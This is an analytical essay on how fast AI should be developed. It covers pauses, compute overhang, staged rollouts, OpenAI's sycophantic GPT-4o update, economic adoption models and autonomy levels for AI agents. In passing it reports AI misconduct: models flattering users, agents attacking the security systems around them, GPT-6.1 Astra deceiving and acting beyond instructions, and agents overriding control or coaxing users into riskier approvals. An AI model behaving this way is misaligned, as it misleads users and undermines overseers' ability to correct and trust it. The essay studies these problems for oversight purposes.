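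David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, opposes slowing AI by law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told AI companies that they could slow down if they liked, but should ask for nothing in return. He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system in which officials approve models. Liability leaves companies free to choose their own speed and gives them a financial reason to be careful, but it works badly when the harm is too large for the company to pay for.

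Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) explains his objection. A proposed set of safety rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, so smaller developers would bear costs that rich companies can easily afford. That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but hardly a reason against slowing the few companies at the frontier. Sacks also doubts that the danger is so great, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic".

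Anton Leicht's essay *Press Play to Continue* also argues against pausing, on the grounds that AI development is going rather well and a pause might end in worse conditions. Leicht cites the small amount of unused computing power, the competition among several developers, and liberal democracies' control of the supply chain. A long pause does carry this risk, but a short one would probably leave the supply chain much as it was.

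The effect of slowing down alone is less obvious in competition between countries. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The size of this effect matters a great deal, because Chinese companies that depend on American models cannot easily overtake the companies that make them.

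### What delay costs

Advocates of pacing generally agree that delay does harm. Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI because it seemed the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. Patients who die before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it. If AI would add one percentage point to the growth of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion a year, a one-year delay would also cost over $1 trillion in annual output, and the loss would recur each year until the economy caught up.

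Delay can also reduce safety. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. AI agents will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and people have a short time to use the best models to strengthen critical systems. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones anybody can download, to approach the capabilities of today's best models. If training slowed, defenders could still use the models they have, but those may not be good enough against later attackers.

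The worst possible result of slowing AI is never getting advanced AI at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that this would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and, in the short run, on huge investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding, in which only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress.

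This changes the earlier calculation, in which a one-year stop was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stop lasts 50 years instead of one. The expected delay is then nearly six years, and the stop must lower the risk by about 4.4 points to be worthwhile. Many people who fear extinction would still accept the stop, especially as 50 years would give researchers far more time. But the result depends heavily on the chance of such a long stop, which Grace considers low and nobody has a good way to estimate.

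### The overhang argument

Suppose the largest training runs triple in size every year, and a government freezes their size for two years. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so when the freeze ends, a company can afford a run nine times as large as its last one. Without the freeze, people would first have used a model trained with three times the computing power, and would have had a year to learn from it. Instead, they go straight to a model trained with nine times the computing power, perhaps within months of the freeze ending.

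*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out two conditions for this to happen. First, the limit must end suddenly or companies must find a way around it, because what they could do without the limit doesn't matter if it holds. For example, a law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress might repeal it.

Second, companies must be able to catch up after a freeze to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts expects them to manage this only in part. A huge training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, which help the company make further progress. A company leaving a freeze would have less of all these than if it had kept going.

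The group, writing when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, doubted that researchers barred from larger training runs would switch to improving algorithms. AI agents can switch more easily than people. If a government limited only the size of training runs today, companies could use the idle chips to run thousands of AI agents looking for better algorithms. The overhang would then be larger than an estimate based on chips alone.

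The overhang argument also conflicts with other objections to slowing. If companies catch up quickly after a pause, a leading company that pauses alone will soon regain much of its lead, as AI Impacts notes, and the world is unlikely to lose AI for good. If a pause ruins the industry's momentum, as wolajacy fears, there will be no sudden rush when it ends. An opponent of slowing can worry a little about each of these outcomes, but cannot expect all of them to happen in full.

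Governments could reduce an overhang by raising the limit gradually. In the example, if the permitted size doubled each year, runs would be four times as large after two years. Companies would then be behind by a factor of 2.25 instead of nine, and people would have seen the models in between. AI Impacts suggests either a rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs. A government could also cap the computing power that companies spend on research, tax its use below the cap, and adjust both as evidence arrives. Officials would still have to decide when to loosen the limits, under pressure from everyone waiting for them to do so.

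### Why slowing might not meet the rate condition

Someone can accept the rate condition and still oppose slowing. In the earlier worked example, at a speed of 1 a day with weekly corrections, A moves 7 between corrections, when only about 5 is safe. Halving the speed reduces this to 3.5. But supporters of iterative deployment fear that a slower release would also make people take longer to see what is wrong. If they need two weeks instead of one, A again moves 7 between corrections.

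People who worry about rivals can point out that the relevant speed is the combined speed of all AI systems. If a careful company that causes a fifth of the movement stops, the total speed falls only from 1 to 0.8 a day, still above the safe limit of 0.72. It falls even less if rivals take over the company's customers. An overhang could also break the condition later, when the limit on deployment ends. People who object to delay itself may agree that slowing would meet the condition and still think it is not worth the delay.

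### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement among supporters of pacing, stopping, iterative deployment and competition comes down to questions of fact:

1. **How much can people learn only from wide use?** If internal tests and small releases reveal most omissions, delaying a public release loses little evidence. OpenAI's trial with its own staff is encouraging, but a small group cannot show how a system changes a whole society.
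2. **Will lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones?** Iterative deployment and pacing both depend on this. People who want to stop doubt it, at least for superintelligence.
3. **How much time does safety research need, and does it need stronger models?** If it needs many years and can proceed with current models, stopping looks much better than pacing. If progress requires stronger models, a long stop would waste much of its time.
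4. **If a careful developer slows down, who overtakes it, and how soon?** The answer depends on the size of its lead, how much its rivals rely on copying it, and whether they would slow down too.
5. **How fast would progress catch up after a limit ended?** Fast catch-up makes an overhang more dangerous but a pause less costly to the leader.
6. **How likely is a temporary stop to last for decades?** Grace and wolajacy disagree about this more than about almost anything else.
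7. **How likely is a catastrophe at the present speed?** Sacks thinks people exaggerate the danger. Häggström thinks it is so great that a company should stop even if nobody else does.

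## Whether staged rollouts reveal a wrong objective in time

Staged rollouts are a compromise between learning from use and limiting harm. A company usually starts with its own staff, then adds selected partners, then a small share of users, and finally everyone. Before each step, the company needs a criterion for advancing, such as a maximum rate for some kind of failure, and a way to withdraw the system if it doesn't meet that criterion.

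OpenAI now also stages access to its models before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three phases. Researchers first work with a model in a closed environment, then staff use it under close monitoring, and then the public gets it, with protections against misuse and misbehavior at scale. The model must pass a review before moving to the next phase. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI also added an alignment test that can block internal use. This is a sensible precaution, since the attack on Hugging Face came before any release.

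A company can easily withdraw an AI system only while it runs the system on its own computers. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Anyone with a copy could then keep running the model whatever Stability AI decided, so the later stages of the rollout would have little effect.

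### How many uses it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault occurs with probability p each time someone uses a system, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no fault in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p uses (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20), which leaves a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 uses to find with 95% probability.

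How long a staged rollout takes to reveal a wrong objective depends on the stage. Suppose a company releases a system to its 1,000 staff, who each use it 20 times a day, and then to 5 million people, who each use it twice a day. The second group is 1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| How often the fault occurs | Uses needed | Time with 1,000 staff | Time with 5 million users |
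|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours | under a minute |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4 years | 3 days |

Staff can find the common faults but have almost no chance of finding the rarest ones in the table. These still matter, because if all 500 million people used the system twice a day, a fault that happens once in 10 million uses would happen 100 times a day.

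People can use the same formula to decide when to advance to the next stage. If n uses pass without a fault, they can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 3/n of uses. One day of staff use without a fault, or 20,000 uses, only rules out rates above about 1 in 6,700. At a billion uses a day, a fault just below that rate could still cause about 150,000 failures a day.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that people notice every fault that occurs. If people recognize only one occurrence in ten, they need ten times as many uses. Early users may also use the system differently from later users. Engineers who mostly ask for help with code will not discover how it treats someone going through a divorce, however many times they use it.

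*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, to address the problem of unrepresentative testers. This would widen the range of uses people try. Outside auditors would also have less reason to fear that the company will cut off their access if they publish something unflattering.

### Harm that takes months to build

A harm that develops slowly in each person takes as long to appear in a large test as in a small one. Suppose a chatbot makes people unable to make decisions without it, but only after six months of regular use. One week into a test, nobody has used it for more than a week, whether the test has a thousand users or a hundred million. The larger test exposes far more people to the harm without revealing it any sooner.

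There is an exception if some people develop the problem much sooner than others. If one person in 10,000 becomes dependent within a week, a million users will include about a hundred early cases, while a thousand users will probably include none. Someone then has to recognize those hundred cases as a warning rather than ordinary variation, which is easier if the company keeps a comparable group on the old version.

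For slow harms, the most important factor is how long the first group uses the system before everyone else gets it. If the first group starts two weeks early, it reaches the six-month point two weeks before everyone else. If the company then needs a month to find and fix the cause, the fix arrives two weeks after everyone else has reached that point. The head start must therefore be at least as long as the correction takes, which is the rate condition again. It must be longer if a partly developed dependence persists after the company fixes the chatbot. A company that wants to know about the harm before it exposes everyone has to wait the full six months.

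*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Companies that release a new version every few weeks will rarely wait that long.

### A rollout judged by the wrong measure

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed several stages of review.

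OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

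For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody has told the model to flatter users and both signals still measure what they did before.

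The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. Testing the parts of an update separately is therefore not enough.

OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Automated tests of its behavior generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they described a change in tone and style without naming sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

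OpenAI had good test results and a few subjective doubts about the model. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the rollout began.

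OpenAI corrected this quickly, and supporters of iterative deployment can fairly point out that wide use exposed a fault its tests had missed. But expert testers had noticed something before the launch, so OpenAI had some of the evidence it needed and gave it too little weight.

The A/B test gave misleading evidence because it relied on much the same proxy as the training. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred, and how much they used the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them, instead of giving better answers. If a model learns to exploit those quirks in training, its scores will also improve in a test that uses the same ratings from the same people.

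A larger test would have made this worse. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive ratings from 70% to 75%. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the difference is 5 points, give or take about 4. With 100,000 ratings for each, the margin shrinks to 0.4. The company becomes much more certain, correctly, that users prefer the new version, but learns nothing about whether it is good for them. The 3/p formula does not help either, because the fault was common but counted as a success on this measure.

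So a rollout needs at least one criterion that the training does not push up. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and planned an optional early phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. It also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term reactions and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure but still a proxy, since someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

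### Two economic models of how fast to adopt

Economists have also studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Two of their models support nearly opposite recommendations.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and nobody knows when they would find out. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

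People learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. If a sector's damages would exceed its benefits, it should adopt the technology once

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ (mu) is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if the technology is disastrous, and η (eta) is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss if stuck includes all future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced, minus what the new one still produces. The condition becomes easier to meet as μ falls and the new technology improves. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and the most dangerous sectors adopt last.

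In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and future output loses value at 4% a year. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

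| Years from the start | If it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The faster-improving technology takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, against a little over 40 for the slower one, even though people have more to gain from it. The damage grows along with the technology's capability, so being stuck with it is worse. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit should instead adopt sooner if the technology improves faster.

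The figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to treat as forecasts for AI. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of experts about existential risk, and the other inputs are no better supported. The result that adoption should be gradual is more robust than the dates.

Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use such as spreading disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform but terrible for democracy. A single tax on all uses would delay everyone but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that lets the less dangerous sectors choose when to adopt and bars the others until a set date, which stages the rollout by sector instead of by number of users.

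Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models learning differently. In the first of two periods, society chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to adopt. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm and zero adoption cannot reveal it. Gans calls this learning by doing. The alternative is lab learning, in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone adopts AI.

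Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and causes damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, and lab learning has a 60% chance of detecting a harm. The best share to adopt in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
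|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. The cutoff that the draft prints for the reversible case has a sign error in the denominator.)

If there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, adopting it everywhere has an expected result of 1 − 0.35 × 4, or −0.4, in the first period. This is still worthwhile if people can reverse the decision, because they find out whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 65% chance that it proves harmless, and they then gain 1 in the second period, which adds 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59, to the expected result. If they cannot stop, adopting AI everywhere is not worthwhile. When the chance of harm is 20% and adoption is irreversible, people who can learn in the lab should wait,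 while people who learn only by using AI should adopt it for about two thirds of its uses.

The two models differ on whether people learn about harm as time passes or only as they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that people learn as time passes. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that learning from early use could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

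Both assumptions are too simple for many faults. In Gans's model, releasing a system to 1% of users gives only a 1% chance of discovering the harm. In the earlier example, 1% of ChatGPT's users would very probably run into a one-in-100,000 fault within an hour. A small stage can therefore provide nearly all the information about such faults while exposing few people to them. Gans's policy advice fits this better than his model does. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

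Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, appear only after people have used a system for some time. They can't appear while the chatbot is still in the lab, but once a few thousand people have it, adding more users mostly increases the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to expand gradually fits this case well, provided that the chatbot is released to some users in the first place.

The case for learning by doing is strongest for harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a system. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. A trial on 1% of users, spread across all regions, will miss this. A company could instead release the system to nearly everyone in one city. This would reproduce some of the effects of wide use, but not those that depend on a national labor market or election.

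Both models also assume that a period without visible problems is evidence that nothing is wrong. The GPT-4o test showed no problem because OpenAI was measuring something that flattery improves. If people use a bad measure, they become more confident as time passes and use grows, so it is unsafe to follow either model.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known early staged release was GPT-2's in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Over nine months, OpenAI released the smallest version in February, one with 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) in May, and then versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the aim as allowing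 time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and for society to adapt.

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which helped persuade it to publish the two largest versions. The delay therefore did more to increase confidence than to produce corrections. Even that confidence had limits, because each stage released a larger model rather than giving the same model to more users. If the small model is too weak to write convincing propaganda, the absence of propaganda is little reassurance about a model with twelve times as many parameters. And since anyone could download each version, OpenAI could not withdraw a model it had already released, even if it cancelled the next stage.

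By 2026 companies mostly staged the release of their strongest models by limiting who could use them. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. The restriction presumably cost Google some revenue, but it kept its place in the rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while access was still limited. Limited access is not evidence that a company is correcting anything, because companies also hold products back for commercial reasons, such as waiting for a rival to launch.

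OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. During the delay, OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

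The few weeks of delay can't explain all of these large improvements, because the comparison is with an older model and OpenAI says that Astra's better behavior came from several long-running research projects. The second test also covers a fault that OpenAI already knew about, so it is good evidence that the company fixed that fault but much weaker evidence about others.

OpenAI also staged the release, first giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities and planning to extend that access to more people working on defense. It expected the added safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work by ordinary users, including work with no obvious connection to security.

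OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do, without checking back for further directions.

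OpenAI had made the opposite decision with GPT-4o in 2025, when it let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. In 2026 it gave up a model because of its behavior in alignment tests, even though it expected the model to be much more useful. This kept the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch. The tests could reveal the problem because they checked directly for deception and unauthorized actions rather than measuring whether users liked the results.

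The delay was short. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. That release does not by itself show that OpenAI removed the deception. On September 1 the company had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and before the end of the month it rejected the next version for deceiving people. Good behavior in one model appears to be weak evidence about the next, even when the two are only weeks apart, so each new version has to go through the stages again.

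## How long an AI agent may work before a person checks

A staged rollout limits how many people use an AI system, but even an agent with a single user can do a great deal before a person checks its work. Autonomy limits are meant to restrict how much it can do between checks.

### What a limit can cap

The simplest limit is a cap on running time. It sets the longest interval between checks, δ in the rate condition, but does not control how much the agent changes during that interval.

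Restricting which tools an agent can use and where it can act limits what it can affect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement, from its agency, its capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that runs all week with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and very little agency, while one that has a web browser and a password but always asks before acting has very little autonomy and a lot of agency.

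Companies can also cap spending on agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, or about $16 a minute. At that rate, a $500 limit would stop the agents after about half an hour. If a researcher started twice as many agents, the limit would stop them after about a quarter of an hour, whereas a time limit on each agent would allow twice as much work. But a spending cap does little to prevent mistakes that cost almost nothing to make, such as deleting a folder.

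The last kind of cap lets an agent take any action that people can undo, but requires it to stop before one that they can't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's API (the interface that connects other companies' software to its Claude models) appear irreversible. Emailing a customer is one example. An agent that had to ask only before such actions would stop about once in 125 actions, which seems a small burden.

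The rule is harder to apply than the figure suggests. Claude itself made these estimates, judging each action separately, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues add that seemingly safe operations can combine in harmful ways. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and later make the folder public. People can undo both steps, but they can't recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

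### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user:

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Everything; the agent takes no action without a request or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
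| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads for long stretches and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or an action that needs approval | The user supplies passwords and approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

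The paper follows one user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States through all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. At level 1, the user chooses what to read, and the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. A level 3 agent does most of the research but asks which areas to explore further. A level 4 agent chooses its own datasets and asks only for passwords and for approval of the report's format. A level 5 agent writes the whole report alone.

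Only the level of autonomy changes in the example, which supports the paper's main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A company that builds a more capable agent does not have to let it work unsupervised for longer.

However, the scale does not measure how long an agent runs. A level 4 agent may run all night if it meets no obstacle, and a level 5 agent with a ten-minute limit may change very little. At level 5, the user also can no longer revise the objective while the agent is running, and can only let it continue or switch it off. A useful limit therefore has to specify both the user's role and the maximum time between checks.

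Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add more human involvement until it succeeded often enough. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who changed any of these would have to renew it. This requirement is sensible but demanding when companies release new models every few weeks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely controlling undersea equipment.

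### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They grade autonomy by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which developer-written path to follow, then which function to run, then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

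Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code without such limits can create security breaches that no developer foresaw, and may override human control. The paper considers 14 values. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some of them, such as efficiency, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control.

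Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The example strongly supports requiring an independent check before an irreversible action, but it is a weaker reason to stop agents from working alone on things people can undo. It also suggests that a check needs separate evidence, since officers who had only the faulty system's output might well have believed it.

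Supporters of full autonomy hope that it would help people understand human intelligence, or that a fully autonomous AGI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if people build AGI, they should always keep some control over it.

The paper defines full autonomy, its top level, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so how much its proposal would forbid depends on what counts as constrained. If an agent inside a sandbox counts, the proposal mainly demands constraints that the agent can't remove. If not, it would ban coding agents, which write and run new code every day and are one of the most common uses of AI.

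Feng and colleagues hold a view close to the milder version. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The possible exceptions are cases where human involvement would make the result worse or where a closed environment contains the consequences. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for the second exception, because the agents began it from an environment that OpenAI believed was closed.

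### How people use agents in practice

Most work with agents is far from fully autonomous. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns last far longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users arrived or because people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

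The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably explain only part of it. Users may have come to trust the agent, or given it more ambitious tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do more unchecked work in a shorter turn.

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

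People supervise AI agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. They have some involvement in 87% of the actions agents take through Anthropic's API on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask the user a question over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, though it may not ask at the right moments.

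These figures are from early 2026 or before, and use has since grown. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many people must be gaining experience quickly. The agents have improved too. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure.

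Anthropic concluded in a February study that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It compared the turn lengths in the study with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is too low to leave an agent alone with anything important. The estimate also measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic acknowledges.

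### Earned trust or falling vigilance

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less, so the data are reasonable evidence that experienced users still supervise, though not of how many mistakes they catch.

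Suppose users interrupt 9% of turns and every interruption corrects a mistake. If the agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns, users catch nine mistakes out of ten. If they give it harder tasks and it makes a mistake in 30% of turns, users who still interrupt 9% of turns catch only three out of ten. Anthropic accepts that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, so they could be interrupting more often while catching a smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

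Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The increase in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asks about every action until the user changes a setting, so some people may only be adjusting the product to their taste. Others may have quit after a bad experience, long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group of users.

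To test directly whether users' trust in an agent is justified, researchers could plant known mistakes in its work and measure what share users catch, and how quickly. Researchers would need to follow the same users as they gained experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. If users kept catching the same share while approving fewer actions by hand, their trust would seem justified.

Companies could also check their existing records for signs that users trust an agent too much. When a new version makes more mistakes, attentive users should soon go back to approving actions by hand. They should also be selective, letting an agent edit a draft without asking but not email a customer. If people who approve everything automatically later have to reverse much more of the agent's work than other users do on comparable tasks, they are probably trusting it too much. Without such data, the earlier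 study in which 36 people felt confident while missing silent defects is a good reason for caution. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in less friction, but its advice seems right for most programming, where people can test the result and undo it. Someone who approves hundreds of actions may also not really be deciding on each one. The advice suits irreversible actions, such as sending an email, much less well, because people can't undo them by intervening afterwards.

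### What waiting costs

If an agent works for T minutes and then waits W minutes for a person to check its work, it is active for T/(T + W) of the time. With a 30-minute limit and a 60-minute wait, it is active a third of the time.

| Limit on each stretch | 5-minute wait | 1-hour wait | 16-hour wait (overnight) |
|---|---|---|---|
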